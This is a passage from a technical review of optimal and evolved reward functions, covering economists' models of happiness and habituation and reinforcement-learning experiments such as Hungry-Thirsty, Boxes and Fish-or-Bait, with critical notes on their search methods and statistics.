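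The calculation of b also depends on the assumption that the agent never treats its own urges as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels think that a rational person today should sometimes do so, for instance by taking a craving in pregnancy as a sign that the food is good for the baby. They doubt that people reasoned this way during most of human evolution.

### A happiness signal with a limited range

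Samuelson and Swinkels attach utility to acts, but Rayo and Becker attach it only to results in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; final version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2007). They reason that the agent knows its surroundings and is the better judge of how to achieve those results. Their agent is a gatherer who picks a plan, collects an uncertain amount of fruit, and then feels happiness that depends on the amount. She chooses the plan with the highest expected happiness.

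She has two limitations. Her happiness must lie between 0 and 1, because the strength of the signal a brain can produce is limited. She also can't rank two plans if their expected happiness differs by ε or less, and chooses at random among the plans she can't tell apart from the best. The problem is interesting only when both limits apply. If she could perceive any difference, every signal that rises with the amount of fruit would lead her to the best plan. If happiness had no bounds, a steep enough signal would make any difference perceptible.

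Suppose the best plan brings in 10 kilos of fruit on average and another brings in 9, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kilos, and let ε be 0.1. If happiness rises in a straight line from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 kilos, the plans have an expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.45, and the gatherer can't tell them apart because the difference is smaller than ε.

Let V(y) be the happiness from y kilos, and let f₁₀ and f₉ be the probability densities of the harvest under the two plans. The difference in expected happiness is

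∫ V(y) · [ f₁₀(y) − f₉(y) ] dy

The bracket is positive for harvests above 9.5 kilos, which are more likely under the better plan, and negative for harvests below. The integral is therefore largest when V is 1 above 9.5 and 0 below. With this step, expected happiness is about 0.60 under the better plan and 0.40 under the other, a difference of 0.20, and the gatherer now chooses correctly. As the rival plan gets closer to the best one, the step moves closer to 10. Rayo and Becker prove that as ε shrinks to zero, the threshold converges to the expected harvest under the best plan.

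The sharp step comes from the model's simplifications, since real happiness has more than two levels. If strong emotions in either direction strain the body, the best signal can be a smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest at the expected harvest. If that strain is modelled as the square of the deviation from a neutral level, and the bounds are ignored, the best signal is a straight line. The step also becomes a more gradual slope if the gatherer knows things about her prospects that evolution could not build into the signal.

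### Habituation and the neighbours

Now suppose the trees bear more fruit, and the two plans bring in 20 and 19 kilos. If the threshold stays at 9.5, both plans pass it almost every time, and their expected happiness differs by about one part in a million. The gatherer would be content with either plan, and with many worse ones. To keep helping her tell better plans from worse ones, the threshold has to rise with her prospects. Rayo and Becker identify this rise with habituation.

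How the threshold should rise depends on how conditions change. If they drift at random, last season's harvest is the best forecast of this season's, so it should be the threshold. She is then happy only when she improves on last season. Because the threshold accounts for everything predictable, only luck puts her above or below it, and her average happiness is the same in rich times as in poor ones.

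Comparison with other people follows from the same logic. If a drought hits everyone, the neighbours' average harvest shows how much of a poor harvest was due to the weather. When both effects are present, the best threshold is her own last harvest plus the change in the neighbours' average since then. A neighbour's sudden success lowers her happiness at first, but she gets used to this too.

A gatherer who knows that a big harvest will raise next year's threshold might hold back to keep it low. Rayo and Becker offer two reasons this may not happen. She may not foresee her own habituation, which fits a common finding in psychology that people underestimate how far they will adapt. Or the threshold may depend on what her best effort would have produced, in which case slacking doesn't lower it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, propose a different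 solution. If the utility that guides choices is separate from the utility that a person later experiences, anticipated adjustments distort decisions less. People would then routinely expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get, as psychologists report.

### Searching for the value of dissatisfaction

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested habituation and comparison on agents that learn. They used the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, with a Q-learning agent in a small simulated world of squares containing food. Fitness was the total of the ordinary reward r (1 at the food, −1 at poison, 0 elsewhere) over a lifetime. The agent learned from

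f = w₁ · r + w₂ · ( r − Q(s, a) ) + w₃ · ( r − ρ )

The second term compares the reward with what the agent already expected, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues tried every combination of weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 1,330 reward functions, along with a range of aspiration levels. They also tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration for the rewards they compared, and averaged fitness over 100 environments.

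| Environment (7 × 7 squares) | r only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the reward for visiting an empty square negative (−0.9 with an aspiration level of 0.9). The agent's table starts at zero, so squares it has not tried look better than those it has, and it keeps moving to new ones. An agent that learns from r alone comes to value the food's location at up to 100, so when the food moves, it takes a long time to unlearn this. With comparison or expectation in the reward, that value is much lower and falls quickly.

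Dubey and colleagues chose the best rewards and reported their scores on the same 100 environments, which biases the chosen rewards' scores upwards. The gap between 1,322 and 2,097 is far too large for this bias to explain. The gap between 2,669 and 2,846 is less certain, since scores in that environment had standard deviations of more than 500.

### The same agent with different settings

Some algebra shows where these gains come from. Put f into the Q-learning update, write W for w₁ + w₂ + w₃, and collect the terms in Q(s, a):

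Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + w₂) · [ ( W · r − w₃ρ + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ) / (1 + w₂) − Q(s, a) ]

This is the update of an agent that learns from a rescaled r with a constant subtracted, using a learning rate of α(1 + w₂) and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). The expectation term therefore makes the agent learn faster and look less far ahead. At w₂ = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 falls to 0.9.

Subtracting a constant at every step is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state, so by Wiewiora's result it is equivalent to starting the table with higher values. With comparison alone, ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the agent behaves like one that learns from r and starts with every entry at ρ/(1 − γ) = 90. Staying at the food forever is worth 100, so every square starts with a value close to the best possible.

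Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting values. With a fixed aspiration level and learning rate, the two match exactly algebraically, but only if the starting values are set to one particular number. Less optimistic starting values, or an aspiration level that changes during life, would produce different behaviour.

They started every table at zero and fixed the discount factor at 0.99, and they leave open how the discount factor interacts with the new terms. The improvements hold for an agent with those settings, but an engineer who could change the settings could get the same behaviour without changing the reward.

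### When comparison hurts

Even in the small worlds, the aspiration level had to suit the environment. If it was too low, the agent settled for empty squares, and if it was too high, the agent rated every place it had tried as terrible and learned a poor policy.

In a larger world of 13 × 13 squares, where food was harder to reach, agents with comparison alone scored 103, against 130 with expectation added and 134 with all three terms. In a simplified version where each meal sent the agent back to the start, the squares near the start acquired such low values that the agent began to avoid the food. One agent learned a three-step route to the food from the square next to it. In a four-square demonstration of the same effect, the aversion eventually wore off, as it should if comparison only changes the table of values the agent starts with.

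Dubey and colleagues also used bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten options with uncertain payoffs. When the options were nearly identical, comparison made no difference to fitness (4,786 against 4,792 for r alone), but the agent's own reward was lower throughout. When the payoffs drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration level had a fitness of 30,880, compared with 32,220 for r alone. An agent whose aspiration level kept rising reached 34,609, though its own reward kept falling.

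In a stable task with clearly different options, the best comparison agent scored 4,796, but UCB, a standard exploration algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, scored 4,876 with no aspiration level. This result bears on Dubey and colleagues' reply to the economists that habituation and comparison could have evolved for their learning benefits "regardless of the agent's constraints". Their agents explore by occasional random choices, which is itself a severe constraint, and comparison helps largely by making up for it.

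### Enough to produce a motive

This work shows that some pressure would be sufficient to favour a motive, which refutes the claim that habituation or temptation must be a defect. It is weak evidence about where human motives came from, because quite different pressures can favour the same motive. For example, habituation follows from blurred perception in Rayo and Becker's model and from slow learning in the simulations. Rayo and Becker also mention Frederick and Loewenstein's proposal that habituation protects the body from prolonged extremes of emotion.

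The simulations could test only whether expectation and comparison are useful, because the reward space included no other additions. Dubey and colleagues also treat the agent's reward as its happiness, which they acknowledge blurs the distinction psychologists draw between liking something and wanting it. This assumption also matters for their suggestion that successful agents have to be somewhat dissatisfied. The agent that starts with every entry at 90 makes the same choices as the one with high aspirations, but it never receives a negative reward for standing on an empty square.

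Telling the explanations apart would require predictions on which they differ. Rayo and Becker make a fairly specific prediction that a person should be happier now if a neighbour earned more in the past, given what both earn today. Samuelson and Swinkels's prediction is less definite, because they expect stronger built-in urges where people's information is worse but also construct a case in which the pattern reverses.

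## Exhaustive search in small simulated worlds

The economists could solve their models with algebra, but a Q-learning agent's behaviour keeps changing for thousands of steps. So in 2009 Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a long list in two simulated worlds, Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes. Sorg added a third world, Fish-or-Bait, in his thesis.

All three worlds are 6 × 6 grids with a few walls. The agent can move one square north, south, east or west, and it has two other actions in each world. In the 2009 worlds, the walls form four rooms joined by gaps, and moves sometimes fail.

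A candidate reward function assigns numbers to a few facts about the agent's situation, such as whether it is hungry, but not to its location. Singh and colleagues averaged each candidate's fitness over many randomly drawn layouts, repeated this with different learning and exploration rates, and used the highest average as the candidate's score. In every run, the discount factor was 0.99 and the agent's table started with random entries within 0.001 of zero.

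### Food, water and a small penalty for thirst

In Hungry-Thirsty, one corner of the grid has an endless supply of food and another has an endless supply of water. The two corners are chosen at random and stay fixed for the agent's lifetime, which gives 12 possible layouts. The agent's extra actions are eating and drinking. Eating makes the agent not hungry for one step, and fitness is the number of steps it spends not hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but eating fails whenever the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

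The agent is either hungry or not and either thirsty or not, so a reward function here consists of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A fitness-based reward can use only two different numbers, one for being hungry and one for not. They call it a simple fitness-based reward if the number for being hungry is 0.

Many rewards beat the best fitness-based one throughout the agent's life, and the simple kind did very poorly. The best reward of all was this:

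| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fed but thirsty agent gets more reward than one that is fed and not thirsty, but the agent can't aim for the larger reward. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it ends up fed and thirsty only if thirst returns on the same step, which happens after one meal in ten. It learns from the average reward, about 0.55 per meal.

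The top row matters more because the agent spends most of its life hungry. Singh and colleagues call the difference between its two numbers, 0.04 here, the thirst penalty. They plotted the best fitness reached at each penalty size, and it peaked sharply at 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward had a positive penalty.

Without a penalty for thirst, the agent can still learn to drink, but slowly. It has to drink, cross the grid before thirst returns, and eat. The value of the meal then has to spread back through the table to the drink, and Q-learning corrects only one entry per step. With a penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. Avoiding ten steps of thirst at 0.04 each makes a drink worth about 0.4, somewhat less than a meal.

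Suppose the penalty were far larger, with a reward of 0.5 for not being thirsty and −0.5 for being thirsty, whether or not the agent has eaten. An agent that stayed beside the water and drank whenever it could would be thirsty on about one step in eleven and would receive about 0.41 per step. Food would add nothing, and fetching it would risk a long walk back while thirsty, so the agent would stay by the water and its fitness would be zero. In milder cases from the experiment, some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best reward did, but the agent ate too rarely. Under the best reward, an agent that stays by the water averages about −0.014 per step, so it has a reason to leave.

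The penalty of 0.04 depends on the overall scale of the rewards. If all four numbers were halved, the penalty would be 0.02, but the agent would behave almost exactly as before, because Q-learning depends on the relative sizes of rewards and the starting entries are close to zero. The peak's position and apparent width therefore depend partly on which values were tested and on the upper limit of 1. The balance between drinking and eating is a more robust result.

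### What the reward supplies and what the agent learns

Hungry-Thirsty shows the split that Singh and colleagues had predicted between the reward and the agent's learned values. Thirst always prevents eating, and the best reward makes thirst unpleasant. The corners that hold the food and water change from one life to the next, so each agent has to find them. Singh and colleagues show the policy of one agent that learned to go back and forth between the two. Its policy elsewhere on the grid was mostly random, because it rarely went there after learning.

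The experiment fits the prediction but tests it only weakly. A reward that ignores position can't encode where the food is, so the designers imposed part of the split when they chose the reward space. If the search had included rewards that depend on position, it might still have found a useful one, since food and water are always in corners.

### Boxes worth opening

In Boxes, two corners each hold a box, which gives six possible layouts. The agent's extra actions are opening a box and eating. When it opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent can eat the food inside only during the half-open step, after which the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and it then contains food again. Fitness is the number of meals.

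Singh and colleagues ran this world in two versions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can gain fitness in that half, whatever its reward.

The reward can depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes. Only seven combinations can occur, because the agent can't open two boxes at once and a box is always fully open by the time the agent has eaten from it. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions over these seven cases. The 2010 article by Singh and colleagues gives the winners, where "fitness-based" is the best reward that depends on hunger alone:

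| Agent | Boxes | Constant, best | Constant, fitness-based | Step, best | Step, fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
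| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function gives a hungry agent more reward for a half-open box than for anything else it can experience while hungry. In every layout, opening a box is the last step before eating. If an agent beside a closed box picks among its six actions at random, it has a one in six chance of opening the box, but only a one in 36 chance of opening it and eating on the next step. Rewarding the opening gives the agent something to learn from much sooner.

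The best reward function also gives a higher reward for eating when both boxes are open, so the agent learns to run between the boxes and eat from each. With the best fitness-based reward, it mostly stays beside one box and waits for that box to close. Waiting takes ten steps on average, while the shortest walk to the other box averages fewer than ten across the six layouts. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running back and forth would usually be the better strategy.

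As with water, this can be overdone. Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

### Bonuses for boxes and optimistic starting values

All four rewards in the table give small negative numbers for most hungry steps. These numbers make the agent explore, as higher starting values would, and have nothing to do with boxes. The happiness simulations by Dubey and colleagues show the same effect. With γ = 0.99, the fitness-based reward in the constant condition is equivalent to a reward of 0.705 for a meal and 0 otherwise, with starting values of 0.5.

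A simple fitness-based reward can't produce this optimism, because it never goes below zero. The best reward beat it by a large margin, presumably because of the missing optimism, according to Singh and colleagues. The best fitness-based reward is a better comparison for judging the bonus for boxes, because it has the optimism but doesn't distinguish an open box from a closed one.

The step condition separates the two effects most clearly. During the first 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward receives −0.01 on every step. Every table entry it keeps updating drifts towards −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so it explores but learns nothing about where the boxes are. With the best reward, the agent receives 0.04 more on a hungry step when a box is half-open than on any other hungry step, so it learns the way to the boxes while they are still empty. When food appears, it immediately starts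 eating at a nearly constant rate, whereas the fitness-based agent still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

Singh and colleagues expected the benefit of playing with boxes to be more striking in the step condition, though the bonus for opening them is smaller there. Opening one of two closed boxes raises the reward by 0.04 in the step condition, compared with 0.12 in the constant condition. A small bonus is probably enough in the step condition because no food competes with it for 10,000 steps.

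The 2010 article argues that potential-based shaping would suit this task poorly. The influence of a shaping bonus fades, so the bonus would help only if the habit of handling boxes lasted until the food arrived. For example, if the potential were higher while a box was half-open, the agent would gain a bonus for opening it and lose about the same amount one step later, whereas it keeps the bonus under the reward found by search.

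### A motive nobody wrote in

Someone who watched only the first half of a life in the step condition would see an agent opening empty boxes for no benefit. Singh and colleagues compare this half to a childhood in which an animal can play before it has to feed itself. They call the reward for opening boxes an emergent intrinsic reward because they found it by searching for rewards that maximise fitness, without deciding in advance that opening boxes should be rewarding.

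They chose to let the reward depend on boxes, though, so the search could find a reward that favoured boxes but not one that favoured novelty. Their 2010 article adds a foraging experiment in which the reward can depend on how recently the agent took an action, and the best reward in that experiment favoured actions the agent had not taken lately.

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is also less clear than the labels suggest. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, yet neither act adds to fitness, and the agent needs both to eat. If anything, opening a box is closer to eating, since the food is available one step later. The distinction seems to come from what people call play in animals. This supports the 2010 article's conclusion that the two kinds of reward differ only in degree.

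### Fish or bait

Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes show the best reward adding something to fitness, such as a dislike of thirst. In Sorg's world, it can contradict fitness.

One corner of the grid has an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The agent can eat worms where it finds them, or pick one up and carry it to the fish, which it can catch only if it has a worm. If it chooses to eat on the way, it eats the worm it is carrying. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness and eating a fish adds 1. Since an agent that stays with the worms can gain 0.04 at every step, fishing is better if a round trip takes fewer than 25 steps, but it is much harder to learn.

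This experiment has only one layout, so the gain doesn't come from regularities across layouts. Sorg varies the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent can collect fitness, from 1,000 to 50,000 in increments of 1,000.

The agent is a Q-learner with a table that starts at exactly zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a random action on one step in ten. Its reward consists of three numbers, one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for all other steps. Sorg tried 39 values for each, which makes 59,319 reward functions at every horizon. The best ones fall into three groups:

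| Horizon (steps) | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | Main source of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If its life is shorter than that, it never gets far enough for the reward for fish to matter. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to make up for the meals it missed while learning, so a strongly negative reward for fish keeps it from trying. From 26,000 steps on, it has enough time to make up for those meals. To fish, it has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, and a negative reward for eating worms keeps it from doing so.

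Sorg checked this explanation by comparing the best reward for 25,000 steps with the best reward for 26,000. Agents with the first reward quickly settled into eating worms. Agents with the second gained little fitness for about 12,000 steps, then gained it faster and overtook the others by step 26,000.

Random actions make fishing harder because one of the six actions is eating, so the agent may eat its worm before it reaches the fish. If the walk to the fish takes eight steps, an agent that acts at random on 10% of its steps loses the worm on about 13% of trips. An agent that acts at random on half of its steps loses it on about 50% of trips. Sorg found that the more often the agent acted at random, the longer the horizon had to be before the best reward favoured fish.

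### A reversed preference

A designer can express the same preferences with different numbers. Multiplying every reward by 2 changes nothing for an agent whose table starts at zero. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long lifetimes earns more in total, but it changes how the agent explores. To test whether the searched rewards might only be a better way of expressing fitness, Sorg also searched over c, giving the agent 1 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c otherwise, and used the best c for each horizon.

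With the best of these fitness-based rewards, the agent turned to fish only at a horizon of about 40,000 steps, compared with 26,000 for the best reward overall. At that point, the reward for a worm went from slightly positive to slightly negative, so c dropped below −0.04. The threshold is −0.04 because adding c is equivalent to starting the table at −100c, and eating worms forever is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4. If c is above −0.04, the starting values are below 4, so once the agent has learned what worms are worth, it has little reason to look further. If c is below −0.04, the starting values are above 4, so actions the agent hasn't tried look better than eating worms forever.

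For horizons between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward values a worm above a fish, which no choice of c can do. The designer would still prefer a fish at every one of those horizons. An agent given this different goal scores higher on the designer's measure than one given the designer's own goal.

Sorg ran a separate experiment at each horizon, and chance alone would not keep producing strongly negative rewards for fish across the whole middle range. Chance could plausibly have picked the reward of zero at the shortest horizons, because an agent living on worms seldom catches a fish, so the reward for fish might hardly matter.

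The comparison leaves out potential-based shaping, another way to preserve the designer's preferences. A potential that was higher while the agent carried a worm might have helped it learn to fish sooner without making worms unpleasant. Sorg acknowledges that his search over c doesn't cover every reward with the same preferences. So the reversed reward was the best of those he searched, but this doesn't prove that a designer needs to reverse any preferences to get the same fitness.

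### How thorough the searches were

In an "exhaustive" search, the researchers tried every reward on a coarse list. In Boxes, 54,000 combinations over seven cases come to fewer than five values per case on average. Singh and colleagues chose the values from their experience with various rewards in that world, and Sorg settled on his after several rounds of the experiment, so some of the searching happened by hand before the exhaustive search began. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which wasn't limited to a list of values, and found a better reward for Hungry-Thirsty than the exhaustive search had. This doesn't contradict the original claims, because Barto, Singh and Lewis write in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that they were looking for rewards with an advantage over others, not for an optimum.

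The researchers also picked the facts that the reward could depend on. For Hungry-Thirsty they picked hunger and thirst, the two that matter there, and included no irrelevant facts for the search to reject. The search therefore shows how to weigh thirst once someone has suggested including it.

Singh and colleagues strengthened their comparison by tuning the learning rate and exploration rate separately for each reward, so the fitness-based reward didn't lose just because its learning rate was unsuitable. The experiment compares agents B and E in Sorg and colleagues' table of six, the case where the designer can tune the algorithm within limits. Fish-or-Bait is closer to comparing A with D, because Sorg kept these settings fixed. Some of the advantage he found might disappear if the fitness-based agent acted at random less often, for example.

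### Are the winners' scores flattered?

With thousands of candidates, the winners may have scored highest partly by chance. The published curves for Boxes show all the candidates, including the winner, averaged over 200 sampled environments. Singh and colleagues don't mention rerunning the winners on fresh samples in either article. Sorg doesn't mention doing so for Fish-or-Bait, though he did rerun the winners of his planning experiment.

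Singh and colleagues report that the differences between types of reward were significant at p < 10⁻⁵ in paired t tests. Such a test assumes that the researcher chose the two rewards before seeing the data. With 54,000 equally good candidates, the highest average would be about four standard errors too high, and a p-value near 10⁻⁵ would not be unusual. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, which raises 10⁻⁵ to 0.03 for Hungry-Thirsty and 0.54 for Boxes. The actual p-values may be far smaller than the reported limit, but the limit alone doesn't establish a significant difference for Boxes.

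The fitness-based rewards also come from a search, but a much smaller one, so luck helps them less. This matters for the short horizons in Fish-or-Bait. Sorg stresses that the best reward beat the best fitness-based one at every horizon, but the lead was only slight up to 25,000 steps. Even if the two kinds of reward were equally good, one would expect the best of 59,319 candidates to lead the best of a much smaller family slightly. At horizons beyond 40,000 steps, the lead was about 450 fish, which luck in a mean over 200 runs is very unlikely to explain.

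Other evidence supports the main results better than the t tests do. In Hungry-Thirsty, none of the rewards that beat the fitness-based one had a negative thirst penalty, as some would have if they had won by luck. In Boxes, the best reward produced visibly different behaviour, with both boxes open far more often. The search could not have overfitted to a few unusual layouts, because the agents were scored many times on every layout, of which there are only six in Boxes and 12 in Hungry-Thirsty. In a rerun, the same rewards would probably have won with somewhat lower scores.

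### Other researchers in the same worlds

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reran the best Hungry-Thirsty reward from the exhaustive search as a benchmark for their own faster search method. They compared it with a simple reward of 1 for becoming not hungry and −0.1 otherwise, which is fitness-based in the broader sense. Their method's reward was almost as successful as both, so the exhaustively searched reward can't have done much better than the simple one in their experiment.

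This result is weaker than the one from 2009, but it isn't a straightforward failure to replicate it, because Dabney and Barto used a different learner, SARSA. Its updates use the average value of the actions the agent is likely to take next, while Q-learning uses the highest value. The learner also chose actions in proportion to how good they looked, instead of usually taking the best-looking one and occasionally a random one. A reward tuned to one learner may well lose some of its advantage with another.

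They also warn that the walls make some layouts far easier than others. A reward tested on more of the easy layouts could score higher for that reason alone, so they tested every reward on the same set.

Hungry-Thirsty has since become a standard test, often in modified form. *LiveTune* (2023), which presents a tool for adjusting settings during training, uses a 4 × 4 grid and counts fitness over 200 steps. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) trains agents for four million steps, more than 50 times the original lifetime. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 people chose between reward functions for this world. These studies use Hungry-Thirsty to test other methods, and the best reward depends partly on lifetime, so their results provide little evidence about whether a thirst penalty of 0.04 was right in the original.

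Researchers still try every reward on a list when the problem is small. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) uses this method for agents with a simulated sense of pain, in worlds where fitness is the time spent at food. In each of two environments, the search ran 300 lifetimes for each of 312,130 reward functions, or about 94 million lifetimes.

The number of reward functions to test rises steeply with the number of facts that the reward can depend on. Hungry-Thirsty has four cases, and giving each case one of eight values makes 4,096 possible reward functions. One more yes-or-no fact would make eight cases and almost 17 million reward functions. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the exhaustive searches of 2009 prompted later work on more efficient searches.

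## Experiments that vary the agent's limitations

The exhaustive searches mostly kept the agent's limits fixed, apart from the changing lifetimes in Fish-or-Bait, so they provide little evidence about why a different reward helps. Sorg and colleagues ran five experiments on this question in their 2010 paper. In each, they took an agent with a known weakness, chose a few reward terms that might offset it, and searched for the best weights.

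No reward can improve on the best possible behaviour, so if a new reward raises fitness, the agent must have been limited in some way. The open questions are which limits a reward can offset and how much fitness it recovers. In the first four experiments, fitness is the average number of worms eaten per step over runs of 200,000 steps, which is long enough that a reward that only sped up learning would make little difference.

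### Planning depth

A bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid. The rows are three corridors that connect only at their left ends, and a worm sits at the right end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two. The bird sees everything, including the worm, and its moves never fail.

This agent plans with a model built from its past experience. It estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ as the fraction of times that taking a in s has led to s′. Before each step, the agent uses the model to work out the best actions for the next d steps, then takes the first one. If several actions look equally good, it picks one at random.

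The longest trip from one worm to the next takes six moves. Eating is the seventh action, and the reward arrives on the eighth step, so an agent that plans eight steps ahead can always plan as far as the next reward. From most squares, an agent that plans three steps ahead finds no reward in any of its plans, so it wanders at random until it is near the worm.

Sorg and colleagues wanted a reward that would make this wandering systematic. They gave the agent the following reward for taking action a in state s:

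β_F · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second term, called recency here, is 0 for an action the agent took in the same state one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. A positive β_c therefore favours actions the agent has not taken recently. With β_F = 1 and β_c = 0, the reward is the fitness-based reward.

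They searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The new reward made no difference at depth 0, because an agent that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference at depths 8 and 9, because the fitness-based reward already produced the best possible behaviour, about one worm every 6.3 steps. At the depths in between, the new reward helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

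The set-up makes the gain zero at both ends, so the finding is the size of the gain in the middle. The result is good evidence that the limit causes the gain, because the world and the reward space are the same at every depth. Sorg expects other limits to show the same rise and fall. The other three worm experiments can't confirm this, because each tests only one level of the limit.

### A worm the agent cannot see

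In the second experiment, the agent plans as far ahead as it needs to, but it sees the worm only when both are on the same square. The best strategy is to remember which corridor ends have turned out empty since the last meal. This agent has no such memory, and its model treats the current observation (location, hunger, and whether a worm is present) as the complete state of the environment.

With the fitness-based reward, the agent gets stuck because of its model. Suppose the agent reaches the end of the top corridor for the first time, finds a worm there and eats it. Its model now contains one record of moving onto that square, and that move led to a worm, so the predicted probability of finding a worm there is 1. When the agent steps away and returns, the square is empty and the estimate falls to 1/2. After nine empty visits the estimate is still 1/10, and the model has no record of food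 anywhere else, so the agent keeps going back. It never finds another worm there, because a new worm never appears where the agent ate the last one. Singh and colleagues, who report the same experiment in their 2010 journal article, write that the model makes the agent "hallucinate" food.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
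| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. The recency weight has to be large to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. An agent with this reward searches the corridors systematically and never stops exploring. It reaches 65% of the rate of an agent that keeps track of the worm's possible locations.

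In the journal article, the agents live for only 10,000 steps. The agent with the best reward eats 408.7 worms and the agent with the fitness-based reward eats 1.086. Singh and colleagues call this an improvement of several orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 376, which is between two and three orders. In the longer runs the ratio is about 8,700. It grows with the length of the run because the fitness-based agent eats one or two worms and then gets stuck permanently. Its rate of 0.0000086 worms per step amounts to only 1.7 worms over 200,000 steps.

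In the longer runs, an agent that acts at random does about 700 times better than the agent with the fitness-based reward, which suggests that the latter is a weak baseline. It takes a random action only to break a tie. An occasional random step would probably have freed it from the trap, but neither publication reports testing such an agent.

The recency term changes what the agent prefers and also partly makes up for missing memory by supplying some. Computing c requires a record of when the agent last took each action in each state, which the agent with the fitness-based reward does not have. Sorg concedes at the end of his thesis that he ignored the computation needed to calculate the reward, and that a designer could in principle move all of an agent's computation into the reward.

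Potential-based shaping would leave the agent stuck, because the agent already follows the best plan according to its model and shaping does not change which plan is best. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a reward that changes behaviour permanently can help here.

### Places the model gets wrong

The third experiment takes place in a world called Dark Room. The worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners. One move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction. A dark room two squares long is in the middle, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares.

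The model represents the dark room as a single place, so it predicts that an agent leaving the room will sometimes come out on the far side. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side. It never learns to cross, though it could walk around the room.

Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for being in places that the model predicts badly. For each transition in the model, the agent keeps a running average ρ of its prediction errors. If the model gave an outcome probability p, the error is 1 − p when the outcome happens and −p when it doesn't. After each error, the average changes as follows:

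ρ ← ρ + 0.1 · (error − ρ)

The penalty is proportional to ρ², averaged over the three things the model predicts: location, food and hunger.

Averaging before squaring separates bad predictions from randomness. If an outcome has a probability of 0.9 and the model has learned this, the error is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the other time, so the errors average to zero. In the dark room, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to coming out at the top, and the agent comes out there ten times in a row. The error is 0.5 each time, and ρ rises from 0 to about 0.33.

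A new agent predicts badly everywhere, so the penalty alone could discourage it from going anywhere. The reward therefore includes a bonus for each action that shrinks as the agent repeats it, and is roughly 1/(n + 1) after n tries.

The fourth experiment puts the same agent in a different world, Windy. A fan in the bottom middle square blows away from the worm, and an agent on that square fails to move as intended 95% of the time. In the agent's model, the worm's position has no effect on where the agent moves next, so the model can't represent the wind correctly. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tries to push past the fan even though walking around would be quicker.

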